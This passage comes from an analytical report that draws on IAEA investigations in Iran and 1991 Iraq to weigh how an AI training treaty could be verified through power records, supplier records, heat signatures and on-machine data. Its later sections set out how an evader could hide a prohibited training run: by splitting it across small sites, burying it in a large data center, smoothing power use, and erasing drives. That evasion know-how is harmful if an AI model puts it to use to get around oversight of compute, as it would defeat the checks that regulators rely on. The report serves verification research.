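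Some US officials and outside analysts interpreted the two particles as remnants of weapons work. Their interpretation fits the later claims about Lavisan-Shian. Albright and colleagues say that Iran tested some of its neutron sources in a blast chamber at Parchin, and those sources contained natural uranium. But two grains also fit more ordinary explanations. Suppose, as in the previous section's hypothetical room, that the swipes picked up 0.5 percent of the grains in the building. The building would then have held roughly 400 grains when it was swiped. If the works had removed all but one grain in 100,000, it once held 40 million, or about 0.2 milligrams of uranium. If the works had removed nothing, it never held more than a few nanograms, which could have arrived on a used machine. An analyst cannot determine from the particles alone which of these happened, so the agency was right not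 to draw a conclusion.

Iran also contested the satellite evidence with an aerial photograph. The agency then acquired new images from several sources, which supported its earlier indications of a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000. It concluded that its information did not support Iran's statements about the building, and that the work done at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. In December 2015 the agency's board closed the whole file on Iran's past work, and Iran still cites that decision as the end of the matter.

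### Kalaye Electric

Iran was suspected of testing centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and said it had developed its centrifuges without using any uranium. Inspectors took swipe samples there in August 2003, after months of construction in which Iran had rebuilt the interior, and still found particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.

Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop, most recently in 2002. It blamed the highly enriched particles on secondhand imported parts, an explanation the agency found largely plausible. The swipe samples therefore exposed a false statement about the workshop but did not show that Iran had produced highly enriched uranium.

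The difference between Kalaye and Parchin was enrichment. Highly enriched uranium would be unexpected in a workshop that had supposedly never handled uranium, so even a few grains would have obliged Iran to explain them.

### Varamin

The IAEA assessed that Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant that milled uranium ore and converted it into uranium oxide between 1999 and 2003. The plant may also have made laboratory-scale amounts of UF₆, the gas used in centrifuges, and UF₄, which is used to make UF₆. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, and it also scraped and landscaped the ground and took away containers.

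The agency sent its first questions about Varamin in August 2019 and got no answers. In January 2020 it requested complementary access, a short-notice visit under Iran's Additional Protocol, and Iran refused. The two sides reached an agreement that August. Inspectors then took samples, roughly 16 years after the demolition, and found anthropogenic uranium particles.

Iran gave no explanation until March 2022, when it said the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The agency replied that neither satellite images from 1999 to 2004 nor the samples supported this, and that a salt works would not explain the uranium. In its 2025 communication, the Permanent Mission of Iran maintains that the site produced salt. It says that extraction stopped because it was uneconomic, and that failing to detect the salt does not prove that nobody produced it. The last point has some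 merit, since a soluble salt could wash away in 16 years. The Mission also says that the alterations affected only one building, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's finding that most of the buildings were gone.

Iran cleared Varamin and Lavisan-Shian at about the same time. Inspectors reached Varamin 16 years after Lavisan-Shian, yet they found uranium only at Varamin, so the passage of time can't explain why they found none at Lavisan-Shian. One likely reason is that a plant that crushes ore and handles oxide powder every day spreads far more dust than a workshop that drills a disc or two. The demolition at Varamin was also less complete, and laboratories had better instruments by 2020. The available evidence does not show how much each of these factors mattered.

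Varamin also shows that a long-lasting trace is of little use if nobody knows where to look. In December 2015 the agency wrote that it had found no indications of an undeclared nuclear fuel cycle in Iran beyond what Iran had already admitted. It later assessed that a conversion plant at Varamin, near Tehran, had been demolished eleven years before that statement, leaving uranium particles on the grounds.

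### Turquzabad

According to Albright and colleagues, the 2025 report describes how Iran decommissioned the Varamin plant in late 2003 and 2004 by measuring, sorting and shipping its contents. The shipment filled 13 containers, grouped by how contaminated the items were, and Iran regarded five of the containers as essential. The shipment included small UF₆ cylinders that were either full or heavily contaminated.

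The agency believes that containers from Varamin eventually reached Turquzabad, the Tehran warehouse site where inspectors found particles despite a layer of rubble. It suspected that nuclear material and equipment had been stored there. Satellite images showed containers coming and going between 2010 and 2018. The agency says Iran dismantled some of them there in the second half of 2018 and moved others intact to a place the agency does not know. Starting in early November, the ground was scraped and landscaped.

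In January 2019 the agency asked Iran what the site was for, and Iran replied that the site had held no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Inspectors took samples there in February, about three months after the scraping began. They found multiple natural uranium particles, whose composition suggested that they came from uranium conversion, which was also suspected at Varamin.

The cloth samples were in laboratories abroad, where whoever had scraped the site in 2018 could not tamper with them. The laboratories continued to analyze them, and in September 2020 the agency told Iran of further results. Some particles were low-enriched uranium with detectable uranium-236, which indicates uranium from a reactor, and others were slightly depleted. They resembled particles that inspectors had found in Iran years earlier and traced to imported centrifuge parts.

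These later particles also showed that not all the uranium had come from Varamin. Conversion does not change uranium's isotopic composition, so the agency concluded that the altered particles had come from another, unknown location. Albright and colleagues report that by 2025 the agency had concluded that material or equipment from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory had also been at Turquzabad. If so, some of that material or equipment may originally have come from Lavisan-Shian.

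Iran first offered an explanation for the natural uranium. The agency tested it by taking samples at two declared plants, a uranium production plant at Bandar Abbas and the conversion facility at Isfahan, and judged it "not technically credible". Iran gave no explanation for the altered particles, and said in 2022 that it could not identify where the containers or their contents had gone.

In its 2025 reply, Iran describes Turquzabad as an ordinary industrial area with depots for detergents, food, textiles, tires and scrap. It says that a tenant made minor changes to the ground at the landlord's request before handing the property back, and that no container left the site intact. It showed the agency footage of workers taking a container apart to demonstrate that the job takes much less time than the agency assumes. Iran also mentions uranium enriched to as much as 18 percent and says it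 has no idea where the uranium came from. The account does not explain why detergents or tires would leave uranium of several different isotopic compositions, though each part is believable by itself, since tenants do level yards and scrap dealers do cut up containers.

### Marivan

Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, had an outdoor range for explosives tests, with two bunkers, and a support area a short distance away. The IAEA had information, including photographs, that Iran tested protective shielding there in 2003 to prepare for using neutron detectors in later explosive tests. Neutron detectors would be of little use in a conventional test, so the preparations suggest that Iran planned a test with nuclear material. According to Albright and colleagues, the 2025 report says that Iran carried out four tests at Marivan with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It also says that Iran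 planned a cold test, in which engineers set off a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapons-grade core. The agency does not know whether that test took place.

Iran does not seem to have hurried to clean up Marivan after 2003. In July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad, satellite images began to show buildings being demolished in Marivan's support area. Iran refused inspectors access in January 2020 but allowed it that August. The inspectors' samples again contained anthropogenic uranium particles. The inspectors could not get into the control bunker, according to Albright and colleagues, and the bunkers disappeared after the visit.

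Iran said the support area had served a mine until 1994, with help from an organization in another country, and had then stood empty. When the agency asked, that country replied that nothing in Iran's information linked the cooperation to the uranium particles. The agency also had satellite images that contradicted Iran's statement that nothing had happened in the area between 1994 and 2018.

Iran said in 2022 that a ministry had sold the area to a private individual, who knocked down the buildings to recover the metal. In 2025 it blamed scavengers for the demolition and said all the debris was still there when the inspectors came. According to Iran, the bunkers had sheltered a team that defused old munitions. After the inspectors left, looters stripped the bunkers, and Iran then demolished them.

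Iran called the photographs of the bunkers fabricated, but they matched both the agency's satellite images and the bunkers its inspectors had seen. Marivan is therefore one of the few places where physical evidence supports the documents that Iran dismisses as forgeries. This match doesn't authenticate the other photographs, including those of the uranium disc, but it makes it less likely that the whole collection was forged.

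In 2022 the agency considered the particles at Marivan unexplained. By May 2025 it listed Marivan, like Lavisan-Shian, as no longer outstanding, but it still maintained that Iran had tested implosion systems at Marivan.

### Could somebody have planted the uranium?

During the 2022 talks, Iran also suggested that a third party might have contaminated Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan to incriminate it, which would explain the particles found there. The IAEA noted that Iran had given no evidence for this. In 2025 Iran said its security services had found new clues, and that it had shown traces of sabotage to the agency's head of safeguards on 28 May. It promised more documents to address what the agency had called insufficient information.

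Someone could conceivably have planted the uranium that inspectors found at Turquzabad. Iran points out that its enemies have sabotaged its nuclear program and assassinated its scientists, and an intelligence service capable of that could also scatter uranium dust at a site. Natural uranium is not hard for a state to obtain. Turquzabad had been in the news for months before inspectors sampled it, and Iran says it installed cameras there only after the publicity. Laboratory analysis can't rule out planting, because dating shows when the uranium was purified, not when it reached the site.

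Even with access to Turquzabad, a saboteur would have had to plant natural uranium that looked like the product of conversion, along with low-enriched and depleted particles that resembled those from Iran's imported centrifuge parts. The saboteur would also have had to contaminate two other sites, one of which Iran had demolished in 2004. Sabotage also wouldn't explain the movements of the containers. It might explain contamination at a single site, but the claim that it happened at three needs evidence, and Iran has published none that outsiders can check.

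### The position in late 2026

In June 2025 the IAEA's board noted the agency's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and found Iran in breach of its obligations to cooperate over undeclared material (IAEA, 2025). The agency still cannot tell whether the uranium metal it links to Lavisan-Shian is missing, was used up, or was mixed into declared stock.

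The investigation has made little progress since then. Israel attacked Iran the day after the board's vote, and the United States joined later that month. Both attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records that Iran had not engaged with the agency on the unresolved sites in the months before June 2026. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have made no complementary access visits since. They therefore cannot take new samples at suspected sites, even ones they can identify from satellite images.

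The IAEA's board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The UK, France, Germany and the United States argued in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the board had repeatedly put off its duty to report Iran and that its patience had brought no improvement. Iran called the decision political and unlawful. In a report on 13 November, the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Its inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant.

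According to information in the agency's 2015 assessment, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led the AMAD Plan, set up a successor organization at the Mojdeh site in Tehran. Israel bombed Mojdeh in June 2025, and satellite images from that summer showed Iran clearing away the damaged buildings. The work has an obvious innocent explanation, since any owner would clear a bombed building. But it has the same effect on later sampling as the razing of Lavisan-Shian, and no inspector took samples before the clearing.

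In the table below, the years elapsed run from the reported end of the suspected activity to the first visit or sampling.

| Site | Years elapsed | Type of cleaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | About 1 (2002 to 2003) | Interior rebuilt | Low-enriched and highly enriched particles |
| Lavisan-Shian | About 1 (2003 to 2004) | Buildings razed, rubble hauled away | No uranium found at the site |
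| Parchin | About 12 (2003 to 2015) | Main building refurbished, other structures demolished, ground scraped | Two particles of processed natural uranium, too few for a conclusion |
| Turquzabad | Under 1 (2018 to 2019) | Containers removed, ground scraped and covered | Multiple natural uranium particles, plus some low-enriched and depleted ones |
| Varamin | About 17 (2003 to 2020) | Most buildings demolished, ground scraped, containers removed | Anthropogenic uranium particles |
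| Marivan | About 17 (2003 to 2020) | Support buildings demolished before sampling, bunkers removed after it | Anthropogenic uranium particles |
| Mojdeh | No samples | Bombed, then cleared | Unknown |

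## Hiding large equipment, from Iraq's enrichment machines to data center hardware

At most of the Iranian sites, inspectors arrived after the equipment had gone and had to rely on dust samples. In Iraq in 1991, they arrived while the government was still moving its equipment and eventually caught up with it on the road. Large machines, the buildings made for them and a man who had worked on them exposed Iraq's enrichment program. Laboratory samples mostly confirmed it afterwards.

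Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991. On 3 April, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and facilities for inspection by the IAEA. On 18 April, Iraq replied that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. Davis and Kay, who later took part in the inspections, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the hidden program employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

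### How the machines worked

Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. An EMIS machine, or calutron, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them into a strong magnetic field. The field bends their paths into circles, and the heavier uranium-238 follows a slightly wider circle than the uranium-235. In Iraq's largest machines the circle had a radius of 1.2 meters, so after half a turn the two beams were about 15 millimeters apart and could land in separate graphite pockets.

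The beams carry so few atoms that a plant needs many machines, each with an enormous magnet. According to figures in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), a large machine working as designed would have collected about two kilograms of uranium a month, only 14 grams of it uranium-235. One magnet with its coil was about 5.5 meters across and weighed more than 50 tons. Iraq planned 70 of these machines and 20 smaller ones at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to make about 13 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Only eight were running when the war began. In their best month they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent.

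Foreign governments and outside experts missed all this before the war, partly because they thought nobody would still use EMIS. Iraq also buried Tarmiya's power lines to conceal how much electricity the site used. The site had no air defenses and few of the fences that usually mark a secret plant, because the army had closed off the surrounding area.

During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the coalition that the site was important, and its bombers destroyed it, although the images had not shown what the building was for.

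### May 1991: stripped buildings and heavy power supplies

The first inspectors reached Iraq in mid-May and went to Tuwaitha, the country's declared nuclear research center. Iraqi staff readily showed them where they had buried the reactor fuel, which the IAEA already knew about. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne 1992), written by a member of the agency's Iraq team, describes stripped buildings and signs of burned records elsewhere on the site. In one area, someone seemed to have wrecked buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from other places over them.

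Iraq had a harder time disguising the power and cooling its buildings had needed. One laboratory at Tuwaitha, Building 80, was supposedly for plasma physics, magnet production and a future cyclotron. According to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), it had a 7.4-megawatt electricity supply and more cooling than those uses seemed to require. By the second inspection in late June, Iraq had torn out even the reinforced concrete floor and the site was level ground, but the first team had already recorded the power supply.

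At Tarmiya, the first team found many identical electrical cabinets and a power supply of more than 100 megawatts to one building. Iraq said the building was a transformer factory, but it had none of the equipment needed to shape metal and wind coils. The inspectors could rule out centrifuges and missiles, but they could not yet tell what the building was for.

Two sources outside Iraq supplied the answer. Veterans of the American wartime calutron program studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. While the first team was still in Iraq, a man fled the country and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge EMIS project. Davis and Kay write that his testimony made the puzzle much easier to piece together. His story explained the power supply, the cooling and the building's layout, all of which the inspectors had recorded independently, so they didn't have to rely on his word alone.

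The second team found another example just outside Tuwaitha, at a site called Al Hamath. The war had not damaged its two buildings, yet Iraq had emptied them and removed parts of the concrete floors. An Iraqi officer said the site serviced trucks, and Iraq later said it was a machine shop. The site had more than a megawatt of power and a large supply of purified, cooled water, which neither use would need. One of the overhead cranes was also strongly magnetized. The team concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

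### June 1991: the trucks

Soon after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried outside Tuwaitha. Over the following weeks, observers saw more than 20 such objects on trucks and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxes under tarpaulins. The discs looked like the poles of very large magnets, and the second team set out to find them.

On 23 June the inspectors went to a military facility at Abu Ghraib, where Iraq refused to let them in. They photographed boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. Iraq opened the gates three days later, after the UN protested, and the site was empty.

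Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every previous inspection. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. The guards kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove about 30 kilometers around the compound to catch the convoy. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that much of the equipment was uncovered, and some trucks had stalled. Security men fired shots, then stopped and searched the photographers, who still kept their film.

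When the UN demanded to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one at Fallujah. The inspectors spent two days documenting that its trucks did not carry the objects in their photographs.

The magnets' size made them hard to hide. Iraq concealed them from the first inspectors by burying them, but moving them later required digging, cranes and heavy trucks, which aircraft or satellites could see. Iraq also could not easily claim that the discs belonged to some other industry once inspectors had close photographs of them and a former employee had described the plant.

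### July 1991: the admission, and what the samples added

On 7 July, with the Security Council considering tougher measures, Iraq gave the third inspection team a list of its enrichment equipment and where to find it. It admitted to working on EMIS, centrifuges and chemical enrichment, having almost 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, and separating a few grams of plutonium. Most of the equipment lay buried in the desert. Iraq had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick.

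The documents from 1991 do not support a decisive role for swipes before Iraq's admission, although the IAEA Bulletin in 2002 gave laboratory samples, including the depleted uranium from EMIS, a large share of the credit. By the Bulletin's account, "further inspections and analyses" then led to Iraq's disclosure. The IAEA's 1991 report on the first two inspections is dated 11 July, four days after Iraq's declaration, and says that laboratories were still analyzing the samples and that the bombing and clearing sometimes made a conclusive result impossible. Its argument that Iraq had used EMIS relies heavily on electricity, cooling, cranes and floor plans. An early result may have added to the pressure on Iraq, but the agency had a strong case without it.

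The clearest laboratory evidence came from machine parts that inspectors recovered after the admission. *Dans les coulisses* (Donohue and Zeisler, 1992) describes how the agency's analysts scraped graphite from these parts with a razor blade and dissolved the uranium in it. Pieces from the beam sources contained natural uranium, with 0.71 percent uranium-235. In pieces from the collecting pockets, the uranium-235 content ranged from 0.06 to 6.84 percent. A machine that splits natural uranium into a light and a heavy portion should leave this pattern, so the parts were good evidence of how Iraq had used them. Samples from bottles of uranium solution matched the enrichment levels Iraq had declared.

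On the fourth inspection, which ended in August, inspectors also checked the declaration by comparing the number of EMIS components Iraq said it had made with the number its workshops could have produced. The two agreed, according to the report to the UN. Such agreement makes a declaration more credible, but it cannot rule out a second set of workshops.

Swipes from four places in and around Tuwaitha also repeatedly contained uranium enriched to 93 percent, according to the seventh inspection's report to the UN. The declaration did not explain this, and Iraq's machines had not produced useful quantities of uranium enriched to anywhere near that level. According to the IAEA's (1991) report on the eighth inspection, Iraq denied making or obtaining such material, apart from reactor fuel the agency knew about, and suggested sabotage by a disgruntled citizen. The agency thought sabotage highly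 unlikely, given how it had collected and analyzed the samples, but it was still looking for the explanation in December 1991.

### September 1991: the papers

After its July admission, Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon. The machines alone could not show whether the denial was true, because a calutron enriches uranium whatever its owner intends to do with it.

Iraq called its weapons project Petrochemical-3 and had been moving the project's files since the inspections began. Inspectors had found almost no documents at the research and production sites. Intelligence then led them to two buildings in central Baghdad, one across the street from hotels where inspection teams had stayed for months. A team of 45 specialists led by Kay entered the buildings at dawn on 23 and 24 September.

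In the first building, inspectors found calculations for an implosion bomb and reports on experiments with explosive lenses, neutron sources and firing systems. The second held personnel and procurement records. They left it with papers and hard disks hidden in their clothes, and Iraqi forces then held them in the parking lot for four days. The inspectors read some of the documents to headquarters over the telephone, in case they lost the originals. They eventually brought out about 70,000 pages. In October, Iraq acknowledged that it had studied nuclear weapons and had built a site called Al Atheer partly for that work.

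Iraq learned from the loss. Iraqi officials repeatedly described a systematic destruction of records after the September search, according to the IAEA's report on the tenth inspection, in February 1992. Iraq had also destroyed weapons without proper documentation, which later did it serious harm. But some nuclear files survived. After Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programs, defected in 1995, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 hidden pages, including new information about a crash program in 1990 and 1991 to make a bomb from reactor fuel.

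### Melted steel and a foreign foundry

Procurement records contributed little to the discovery of the EMIS program, but they were more useful afterwards, when inspectors wanted to know how much equipment Iraq had bought and whether any was missing.

Iraq removed manufacturers' name tags from its machines and filed off serial numbers. On one machine, someone painted over the identifying details between two inspections a few weeks apart. But the manufacturers had their own records. A large foundry in western Europe gave the IAEA a drawing of six iron pieces it had cast for Iraq's State Electric Establishment. At about the same time, a European company had ordered 28 more large pieces, which went to a German port and on to Iraq. The inspectors thought the pieces were parts for EMIS magnets.

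These records showed more than Iraq's own account would have. The foundry's managers said the intermediary would have placed a larger order if the foundry could have delivered fast enough, so the IAEA suspected that other foundries had also received contracts. But the castings did not reveal their use, because Iraq had ordered them in a rough form and finished them domestically. The foundry may not have known what they were for.

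After the war but before the inspections, Iraq's army also took nearly all of a 100-tonne purchase of maraging steel, a very strong steel for centrifuges, to foundries and had it melted into ingots. It ground up the magnets for the centrifuge motors and melted hundreds of tonnes of aluminum parts.

Melting destroyed the shape of the steel but barely changed its weight or composition. Inspectors sorted the ingots by size, weighed a random sample of each size and estimated a total of 95.6 tonnes, give or take 10 percent. The first chemical tests were also consistent with maraging steel. These results supported Iraq's declaration, but they could not reveal any steel that Iraq had left undeclared. According to Albright, Iraq handed over another 17 tonnes after Kamel's defection.

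### Who else has records of a data center

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That is more than five times the capacity of Tarmiya's 175-megawatt substation. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip, so 946 megawatts could run about 946,000 H100s.

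A project of that size needs many outside companies and public offices, most of which keep records. The table shows how long they typically keep them, which varies by country and company.

| Trace | Who has a record besides the owner | How long it lasts | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Satellite operators, planning offices, contractors | Decades in image archives; permits often as long as the building stands | Size, construction dates, later alterations |
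| Grid connection and substations | Utility, grid operator, transformer makers | Years for contracts and bills, often less for detailed meter readings | Maximum power and, from the meter, actual use |
| Cooling | Equipment makers, water utility, operators of heat-sensing satellites | Hours or days for the heat itself, years for bills and images | How much heat the building can shed, and whether machines were running on a given day |
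| Accelerators | Chipmaker, server assembler, shippers, customs | Years; US export rules require exporters to keep records for five | Number, type and first buyer |
| Network links | Telecom carriers, cable contractors | Years for contracts, often only days or months for traffic logs | Which sites had connections and sometimes how much data they exchanged |
| Staff | The workers themselves, recruiters, tax offices | Years for payroll records, decades for memories | Who worked there and, if they talk, what they did |

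These records are useful only if the owner can't order their holders to alter or destroy them. In Iraq, the state electricity company itself ordered some of the magnet parts, so its statements about Tarmiya's power consumption would have been weak evidence. A government that secretly trains a model may likewise control the utility, the telecom company and the planning office, but it is less likely to control a foreign chipmaker or satellite.

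Supplier records are especially promising for AI because only a few companies make the most advanced accelerators. An order for 10,000 top-end accelerators also leaves little doubt that somebody wants to do AI work, whereas the castings for Iraq could have been parts for many kinds of machine. Filing off a serial number may not hide a chip's identity, since many of these chips also carry an identifier in the silicon. But a chipmaker usually knows only the first buyer, and smugglers can resell chips through intermediaries, much as Iraq's European supplier passed on the castings.

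Small gaps in the count matter too. Suppose customs records show 10,000 accelerators going to one company, but inspectors can find only 9,000 and the company says it scrapped the rest. The IAEA accepted a 10 percent discrepancy when it weighed Iraq's steel, but here the missing 1,000 chips could be a working cluster in another building.

Accelerators are also far easier to move than calutrons. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes in total. A dozen or so large trucks could carry them, and loading them would not require special cranes. A photograph of one of Iraq's magnets on a truck was strong evidence because almost nobody else needed a magnet like that. Boxed servers in a photograph would show only that a data center was moving or replacing equipment, which ordinary companies do all the time.

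The power supply and cooling would remain after the servers were removed, as similar infrastructure did at Tuwaitha and Al Hamath, and an inspector could use them to estimate how many chips the building once held. At Al Hamath, the infrastructure was also evidence against the cover story that the site repaired trucks, because that work doesn't require a megawatt of power or purified cooling water. The infrastructure of an emptied data center would not expose a false story in the same way, because the owner could say that the building was a data center.

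### What power use can and cannot establish

Tarmiya's power supply, chemistry buildings and cranes pointed to electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) because very few other activities need all three. By contrast, training a prohibited model can use the same chips, cables and cooling as answering millions of customers' questions.

The electricity meter comes closest to distinguishing them. A long training run tends to keep the chips busy day and night, while customer demand rises and falls with waking hours. A site that drew almost constant power for ten weeks and then dropped to half may well have finished a training run, but it may instead have been running permitted scientific simulations or processing a large backlog of documents for a customer. An owner who expected someone to read the meter could run useless calculations at night to keep power use steady, or schedule the forbidden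 work around customer demand.

Power use can still set an upper limit on what a site computed. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose a real run achieves 40 percent of that. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training, then takes

10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

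or 1,000 chips working for 29 days. At a kilowatt per chip, it uses about 700 megawatt-hours, roughly as much as 65 American homes use in a year.

If reliable records show that a site with H100s used less than 700 megawatt-hours, it cannot have completed the run by itself. A more efficient chip or number format would lower that figure, so an inspector would have to leave a margin. The inspector could use this check to clear a small office or a university laboratory, but not a large commercial site, which uses that much electricity in hours or days of ordinary business.

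### Smaller and dispersed sites

Iraq's centrifuges were much harder to find than its calutrons. Centrifuges need little space and power, so a centrifuge site lacks most of the evidence that exposed Tarmiya. Davis and Kay judged that a state could fairly easily conceal even 1,000 centrifuges, enough to make material for several bombs a year. In 1992 they still worried that Iraq had a hidden centrifuge site, because the parts it admitted buying were much more sophisticated than the machines it had handed over.

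How closely AI training resembles centrifuges in this respect depends on the size of the runs a treaty prohibits. The next table compares the draft agreement's limit with one a hundred times higher, using the same assumptions as above.

| Power for the site | H100s | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megawatts | 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
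| 10 megawatts | 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100 megawatts | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Under the higher limit, an evader in a hurry would need a site with almost as much power as Tarmiya. Under the draft agreement's limit, one megawatt for a month is enough, and many factories and hospitals use that much power. The evader could put the machines in an existing building with an existing grid connection, so satellites would have no construction to photograph.

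The heat would be hard to spot as well. The thermal sensors on US Landsat satellites measure squares of ground 100 meters on a side. A 10-megawatt data center inside one square releases 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as the midday sun delivers. A 1-megawatt site releases a tenth of that, and much of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapor, which the sensors register poorly. An analyst might still notice the building on a cold night, but would also notice bakeries, laundries and small factories. Going by Koopmanschap and Barten's power estimate, heat seems a fair way to check a suspected 10-megawatt site but a poor way to search a country for 1-megawatt sites.

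An evader could also divide a larger training run among several small sites. The chips in a run ordinarily exchange results many times a minute, so developers put them in one place. An evader can reduce this traffic by letting each site train separately for a while and then combining the results, though this makes training less efficient. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can send in under three minutes. If each site did this once an hour, a telecom company would see traffic much like a regular backup.

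But dispersal has drawbacks for the evader. Iraq built a copy of Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, partly so that one plant might survive if an enemy found the other. According to Albright, Iraq gave up its plan to equip both at about the same time because it could not train enough people, and housing near the second site was scarce. Every additional site needs a landlord, a power contract, deliveries and technicians. If each of ten sites had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery (an invented figure), the chance of at least one being found would be about 40 percent. Investigators who found one might then trace the others through shared suppliers or staff.

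The safest hiding place may be a large data center that everyone already knows about. H100s using 1 percent of Colossus 2's power could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. The building, the chip deliveries and the monthly electricity bill would look the same as if those chips had been serving customers. An inspector would need an employee willing to talk, or data from the machines, to find out what the chips had computed.

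## What remains on the machines after a training run is erased

Data from the machines would be the most direct evidence of what a cluster computed, but the owner controls nearly all of it. The earlier example was a run of 10²⁴ operations, which keeps 1,000 H100s busy for 29 days. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so this run could train a model with 100 billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 terabytes of text. During the run, the text, the weights and the records of the work are stored in several kinds of hardware, which lose their contents at very different rates.

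### Working memory

Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of working memory next to the processor, and the weights stay there during the run. This memory is DRAM. Each cell is a capacitor that stores a one or a zero as the presence or absence of electric charge. The charge leaks, so the hardware has to refresh every cell many times a second, which it can't do without power.

Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, in *Lest We Remember*, measured how quickly memory loses its contents once it is no longer refreshed. They filled the memory of six computers made between 1999 and 2007 with a random-looking pattern and counted the wrong bits after various intervals. At normal temperatures, the memory that decayed fastest had lost everything after about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest after an average of 35 seconds. By then half the bits were wrong, which is no better than guessing. Newer memory tended to lose its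 contents faster.

Memory modules lose data more slowly when they are cold. At −50 °C, typically fewer than 1 percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power, and a module in liquid nitrogen lost 0.17 percent in an hour. Halderman and colleagues showed that someone who seizes a running computer can use this to recover encryption keys. But the inspector would have to be in the room with coolant ready when the power went off.

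The processor also has a smaller, faster memory called SRAM for the numbers it is about to use. According to *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), SRAM retains very little after a brief power loss, even at very low temperatures. An attacker can preserve its contents by keeping a steady voltage on the chip's power pin, but this too works only if the machine is still running.

Every chip needs working memory to train a model, and a copy of that memory taken during the run would show an inspector almost everything. A month later, the memory holds only data from the machine's activity since its last restart.

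### Storage drives

Developers regularly save the state of a run to storage drives so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. With common training settings, each checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes in the example. The training text and the program are also stored on drives. All this data can remain there for years if nobody touches the drives.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes how organizations should erase such data. It is the second revision of a US government standard and replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The level of effort matters because a national laboratory has more tools for recovering data than a curious buyer of used drives.

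The July 2025 public draft of the revision distinguishes three methods. "Clearing" a drive usually means overwriting it through its ordinary interface, which protects against simple recovery attempts. "Purging" uses stronger techniques that make recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory but can leave the drive usable. "Destroying" the drive, for example by melting or incinerating it, makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the drive unusable. The draft assumes that governments have access to such laboratories, so an international inspectorate should expect to recover nothing from a properly purged drive.

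The same draft describes several ways erasure can fail. Flash drives have spare cells that ordinary commands can't reach. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, but the user can access only 900. User data may be anywhere on the drive, so overwriting those 900 gigabytes could leave old data in the other 124. Many drives have a dedicated command that covers all the cells, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly. Parts of a physically damaged drive may also still be readable, even if it has a bullet hole through it. Because data is being stored more densely, the draft advises against relying on shredding for anything but the least sensitive material.

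Encryption makes erasure much faster. A self-encrypting drive scrambles everything it stores with a secret key, which it also holds. The owner erases the drive by erasing the key and leaving the scrambled data in place. Chandramouli and Hibbard say erasing the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive. Trying every possible 128-bit key would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion keys a second.

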